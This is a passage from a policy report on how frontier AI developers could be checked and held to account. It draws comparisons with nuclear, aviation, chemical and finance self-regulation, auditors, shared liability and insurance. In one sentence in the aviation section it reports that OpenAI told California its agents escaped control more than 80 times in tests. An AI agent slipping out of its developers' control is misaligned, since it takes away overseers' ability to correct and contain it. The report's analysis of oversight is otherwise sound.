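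### What happens to a company that says no

The four main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who sees the results | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company, perhaps with shared standards later | An internal team and an outside auditor | The company's board | The company should fix the problem, but there is no penalty |
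| American tests before release | The government, in an unpublished framework | Government testers | The government and the developer | No stated penalty, but the government has forced a withdrawal |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, under the AI Act | The company, outside evaluators and the Commission | The Commission, with summaries for the public | Orders and fines under the Act |
| British tests | The institute, with the company's consent | The institute | The company and the government, with some findings published | The institute can publish or advise but not block |

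All four arrangements include outside checks, and all are voluntary. They differ most in what a company risks by refusing. A company that turned down the British institute would lose some goodwill. One that ignored the American testers might lose its best product for weeks, and one that rejected the European code would still face the same fines as everyone else.

When there is no penalty for breaking a pledge, a company's signature is weak evidence of what it is willing to do. Meta signed the White House accord, which has no penalties, but not the European code, which is backed by a regulator. Its objections to the code's copyright rules cannot fully explain this, because a company could sign the safety chapter alone, as xAI had done. Meta may, however, have sincerely believed that the safety chapter was badly written.

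A strong threat is not enough to make an arrangement good. Developers probably fear the American government's power over releases most, because the government can act in days and need not explain itself. But this also makes that power a poor guide to which precautions a company should take. The European threat is slower, but it is tied to particular duties, and a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by meeting them.

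Whatever force the accord has comes from the possibility of a law. Companies might keep to the four layers because they expect Congress to impose something stricter if they don't. They have little reason to expect this while the president who sponsored the accord opposes legislation and the Speaker of the House doubts that members can agree on any. For now, a signatory that skipped its audit would face a greater risk from a state attorney general than from the White House.

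## What would make industry self-policing work?

Under the White House accord, audit reports go to each company's own board, and no outsider has a clear way to punish a company for ignoring them. Self-policing has had very different results in other industries. American nuclear operators set up an inspectorate strict enough that executives lost their jobs. In the American chemical industry, companies wrote a detailed code of conduct, but those that signed it seem to have cleaned up more slowly than those that didn't.

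### How nuclear operators inspect each other

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission recommended strict federal standards and told the nuclear industry to police its own standards too. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company that runs a commercial reactor has belonged to it since, because each expected that an accident at any one plant would threaten them all.

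The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. It describes teams of about 20 people who inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Each team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write up and review its findings. The inspectors also watched the staff handle simulated emergencies.

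INPO then graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant the plant shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities jointly owned, could see INPO's grades and charged lower premiums to plants with better ones. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost this insurance. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO could suspend a member that ignored its findings but had never needed to.

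The utilities fund INPO through dues based on how many plants they have. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. That budget lets it match industry salaries, which government inspectorates often cannot do. A utility that dislikes its grade cannot switch to a rival inspectorate or pay INPO more for a better grade.

INPO has no legal power over a plant, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. Unhappy with the company's response, INPO sent more inspectors and letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The system worked, but it took more than three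 years and needed a regulator that could close the plant.

In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. INPO reports that by 2007 most had none, and that workers' total radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of seven. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and every operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. INPO did not catch every problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO itself blames the damage partly on a poor safety culture.

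INPO keeps its reports confidential so that utilities will be frank with it, but this has also kept some safety warnings from the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditors, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

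An industry's good safety record can also become a reason to weaken the regulator that backs up its self-policing. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less, and that its chairman justifies this partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Several reactor start-ups are hesitating to join INPO. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one takes part in INPO's programme for suppliers. The start-ups may not feel that they share the older companies' fate, at least until they need insurance.

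### What aviation learned from near misses

An inspection every two years will miss many dangers that the people doing the work see every day. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

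Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The reports go to NASA, the space agency, because people would be reluctant to confess to the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names and publishes what others can learn from. Someone who broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which people must report in other ways.

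AI developers could use a similar reporting system. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, and its rivals could have learned from those cases before losing control of their own models. Developers would need to send their reports to a body that neither competes with them nor fines them. However, voluntary reports cannot show whether an industry is becoming safer, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report.

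*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power and concludes that voluntary schemes can play an important part in governing AI too. But these are favourable examples, because both industries already had strong regulators.

### The chemical industry's code of conduct

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Like the nuclear operators, chemical companies found that the public judged them as a group. In 1989 their American trade association made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care, with more than 100 management practices in areas such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

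The programme required members to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the trade association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but, by the end of the 1990s, had never expelled one for falling short.

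*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Federal law made factories report their toxic emissions, so the researchers could follow 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, including many whose owners had not joined. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business, and combined the results for each company.

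Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme, and after it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction while falling behind non-members.

The finding is uncertain. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, this test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

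A later study reached a similar conclusion. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Members' plants had between 0.7 and 3 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants than comparable plants, depending on the statistical method. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and injures its staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, a code without penalties can help companies do what is already in their interest, but it gives them little reason to go further.

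### What made the difference?

The nuclear and chemical programmes began in much the same way, with a disaster that damaged a whole industry's reputation. They differed in what happened to a company that performed badly:

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Full-time inspectors and staff from other utilities | The company itself | The company, plus the outside audits promised in the accord |
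| Who sees the results | The insurer, the regulator and, for grades, every chief executive | The trade association | The company's board |
| Cost of a bad result | Higher premiums, pressure from peers and possible closure | Almost none | Bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit |
| Competition | Weak for much of the period | Ordinary | A race to be first |

King and Lenox suggest that self-policing needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to spot a bad performer and have no stake in protecting it. Information alone may not be enough. Responsible Care later required outside certification, but its members' emissions did not start to fall any faster relative to those of other plants.

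In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reviewed American security rules in industries from chemicals to payment cards and repeatedly found that companies overstate their compliance. The Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basic protections such as a second login step. The department now makes many contractors pass an independent assessment. Health regulators also found widespread violations once they began to audit hospitals and insurers instead of waiting for complaints.

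Outside checkers can fail too. Some companies that scan shops' computer systems for the payment card industry missed known weaknesses, so shops with serious security holes still got their certificates. The office that enforces health privacy rules has had as few as 60 investigators for more than a million organisations.

Fines are rare in most of these systems. Regulators usually give a company time to fix the problem and reserve penalties for serious or repeated violations. The threat of penalties still matters, though. The electricity industry's own standards body ran a voluntary scheme for decades, found that some companies ignored it, and asked Congress for the power to punish them. Congress agreed in 2005, two years after a huge blackout.

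Mitch and colleagues have more testimony than figures on cost. Small businesses complain most, and some have given up defence work because they cannot afford security staff. This is less of a worry for frontier AI, where even a new company needs a great deal of money. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which system produces the best security, because companies publish little about how secure they are.

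The AI industry has some of the conditions that made INPO possible. There are only a few frontier developers, they can afford inspectors, and an accident at one already damages the others. Most of the people who understand the technology work for them, so an inspectorate that borrowed their staff would know much more than a government office.

But AI developers compete far harder than nuclear utilities did. A utility that lent an engineer to inspect another's reactor gave away little, because the two sold electricity to different customers and used similar designs. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see research worth billions of dollars. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected the same difficulty with oil companies, which guard their drilling methods and worry about antitrust law. AI also has no regulator like the NRC, which licenses every nuclear utility and keeps inspectors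 at its plants. The nearest equivalent is the American government's improvised power over releases, but an industry inspectorate couldn't build on the government's criteria because it isn't allowed to read them.

### Who chooses the auditor?

Most plans for AI would use a private auditor instead of inspectors borrowed from rival companies. This protects trade secrets but creates a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client.

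*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which were legally required to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors repeatedly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

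The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy for AI, because judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. Random assignment and a central fund would be simple to copy. Anthropic's proposal to have a third party assign evaluators to companies is a step in this direction.

The conflict of interest is worse when the checker works for the company. The American aviation regulator has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of new aircraft on its behalf. Boeing's staff did much of this work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional inquiry later criticised the regulator for weak oversight. Companies' internal safety teams are still useful, but someone outside the company has to decide whether their work is good enough.

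### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a larger role for private checkers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments, they argue, cannot hire enough experts or rewrite their rules fast enough to keep up with AI, but private companies might. Their system would work like this:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
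2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those results.
3. The law requires every developer to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets it choose which one.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors its clients and penalises those that break the rules.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any private regulator that falls short.

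Developers pay private regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the same results. The regulators could also compete by being lenient, and only the threat of losing their licences would prevent this. Suppose a regulator makes a profit of $10 million a year from each of three developers, that leniency would attract a fourth, and that losing its licence would cost it ten years of profit from the first three, or $300 million. A year of leniency would then lose money on average if the government had more than a 10/300 chance of noticing, or about 3.3%.

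Catastrophes are rare, so their absence is weak evidence that a private regulator is supervising well. Suppose strict supervision keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and lenient supervision lets it rise to 1%. The lenient regulator would still have a 95% chance of going five years without one. The government would therefore have to look at more than results. It could repeat some of the tests itself, or plant faults in a model and see which private regulators find them. Either would require many of the experts that governments struggle to hire, though fewer than regulating every developer directly.

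A market with half a dozen large customers may also be too small for private regulation to work well. A private regulator that depends on one developer for half its income will find it hard to be strict with that developer, and a government that has licensed only two private regulators will hesitate to close one. Private regulation may suit the thousands of businesses that build products on AI models better than it suits frontier developers.

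### A certificate that helps in court

Independent verification organisations are private bodies that the government licenses to judge whether an AI system is safe enough. Applying is voluntary, but a developer that passes gets some protection if someone later sues it. For example, a court might presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have set up such a system, but it did not pass that year. The protection was its most disputed feature. Under two of the bills before Congress, the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, independent organisations would also test models.

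Legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but they get the same protection from a careless verifier as from a strict one. Suppose a developer faces claims for $1 billion and a certificate cuts the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 20%. The certificate saves the developer $300 million on average, whether or not its model is safer. If the developer also picks and pays the verifier, it has a strong incentive to choose a lenient one, and the public could end up less protected than before.

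A law could reduce this danger by assigning verifiers to developers, or by making a verifier pay part of the damages when it certifies a model it should have failed. The government would also need the power to inspect verifiers, cancel a certificate as soon as new evidence appears, and close a verifier that passes everyone. Courts would need the power to set aside the presumption when a developer hid information from its verifier.

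Mitch and colleagues describe a certificate that would carry no legal reward. Developers would form a consortium, submit to outside audits and appear on a public list if they passed. The consortium could remove a company from the list but could not make anyone join. Mitch and colleagues rate this plan below government-enforced standards on both the security it would achieve and how many companies would comply. This rating is a judgement, not a measurement, but it fits what happened in the electricity industry.

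### A single body for the whole industry

Companies cannot choose a lenient checker if there is only one. In American finance, brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, which writes rules, examines its members, fines them and can expel them from the business. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Demis Hassabis proposes a body for AI that would follow this model.

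Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that each developer have a seat on the board of such a body, alongside independent directors whom the government would have to approve. With six member companies, the board would need at least seven independent directors to keep the companies from controlling it. Safety staff on loan from the companies would help write the rules for audits, and the body could require experts to attack a model before its release. Mark accepts that the industry might capture the body but argues that companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public cannot see.

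INPO shows that a board of insiders can be strict. In 2007 all 14 of its directors were utility executives. But each could lose from another plant's accident and had little to gain from another plant's troubles. AI executives would gain a great deal if a similar body delayed a rival's model, so they might be too harsh on each other, or agree to be lenient with one another. They might also share an interest in rules that burden newcomers. The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted any safety body for oil companies to be separate from the industry's main lobby group, as INPO is from the nuclear lobby. AI developers would be wise to keep their safety body separate too.

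Self-regulation is more likely to work with compulsory membership and a strong supervisor. In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary programme that left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. Several of them badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do. In 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". For AI, the supervising agency would need the power to reject weak rules, write its own and stop a release when the industry's body will not.

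### Making rivals share the bill

Another approach is to give companies a financial reason to watch each other. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other developers should have to cover the rest, each in proportion to how risky it is. The idea comes from the funds that American insurance companies pay into, which protect customers when an insurer fails.

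Suppose there are four developers, and Company A, which is worth $100 billion, causes a disaster that costs $400 billion. A pays everything it has and goes bankrupt, which leaves $300 billion for the others:

| Company | Worth | Share of the bill | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $250 billion | 50% | $150 billion |
| C | $150 billion | 30% | $90 billion |
| D | $100 billion | 20% | $60 billion |

Shared liability compensates victims in full, but its main purpose is to encourage precautions before a disaster. Suppose A could spend $1 billion a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5%, preventing an average of $2 billion of damage a year. A can lose only $100 billion, so the precaution saves it just $0.5 billion a year on average, and it declines. The victims would normally bear the other $1.5 billion. Under shared liability, A's rivals bear it instead: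 $0.75 billion for B, $0.45 billion for C and $0.3 billion for D. B could then pay A the missing $0.5 billion and still save $0.25 billion.

Friedman thinks developers might respond by sharing safety tools and agreeing on safety practices and outside audits. The companies would presumably pay the auditors themselves but would have less reason to choose lenient ones, because a danger that an auditor missed at one company could cost every company money. The law could include an antitrust exemption to let the companies cooperate.

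If rivals pay for A's mistakes only after A has lost everything, A has as much to lose as before. It should therefore not become careless, which is a common worry about having others pay. If the government wanted to keep A in business, perhaps because it was close to an important safety discovery, the rivals would have to start paying sooner. Friedman suggests treating their payments as loans that A must repay.

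A more serious weakness is that A's own incentive does not improve. Self-policing therefore depends on whether A's rivals can see what it is doing and persuade it to change. B can offer money, but if A refuses, B has no power to inspect its models or delay their release. In the nuclear industry, INPO, an insurer and the NRC ensured that a utility faced serious consequences when its peers disapproved of its conduct.

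The method for dividing the bill also needs work. Friedman suggests estimating a company's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. None of these falls when a company tests its models more carefully, so a cautious large developer could owe more than a reckless small one. Companies would owe less for being cautious only if the formula included the results of good inspections, which again raises the problem of who carries them out.

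A big enough disaster would cost more than the whole industry is worth. The four companies in the example are worth $600 billion together, so a $1 trillion disaster would leave $400 billion unpaid. Even in the smaller disaster, B, C and D each lose 60% of what they are worth for something they did not do. The Price-Anderson Act limits this danger in the American nuclear industry. Every reactor operator must help pay for an accident if the damage exceeds the responsible plant's insurance, but only up to a fixed amount per reactor. The system can raise about $16 billion. A similar cap would make shared liability easier for AI companies to accept, but it would leave more of the loss with the public.

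Finally, the scheme needs courts to hold the first company responsible. If victims cannot prove that A's model caused the disaster, neither A nor its rivals owe anything. The government would have to settle the question of causation in law, decide each company's share and be able to collect it.

### What insurers cover

Developers who faced a share of each other's losses would want insurance. Friedman suggests they could insure each other, as many of America's largest law firms do, and offer more coverage to members with better safety practices. The nuclear industry's insurer works similarly.

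Ordinary insurers have been cautious about covering AI. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. Others sell special cover for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI product performs badly, such as when a chatbot gives customers wrong information. These policies mostly cover everyday errors, which can produce enough claims for insurers to set a price.

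Developers have little insurance compared with the harm people fear. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. That would cover 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster. An insurer that can lose at most $300 million loses the same amount in a $300 million accident as in a $1 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to ask for precautions that prevent only the larger accident.

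The nuclear insurer has influence because a utility can hardly operate without its coverage and because it learns from INPO's inspections which plants are dangerous. A law requiring frontier developers to carry insurance would give AI insurers the same hold over their customers, but the insurers would still have no history of catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. They would have to rely on someone's inspections, and until those are trustworthy, a low premium may mean only that the insurer, like everyone else, knows little about the danger.
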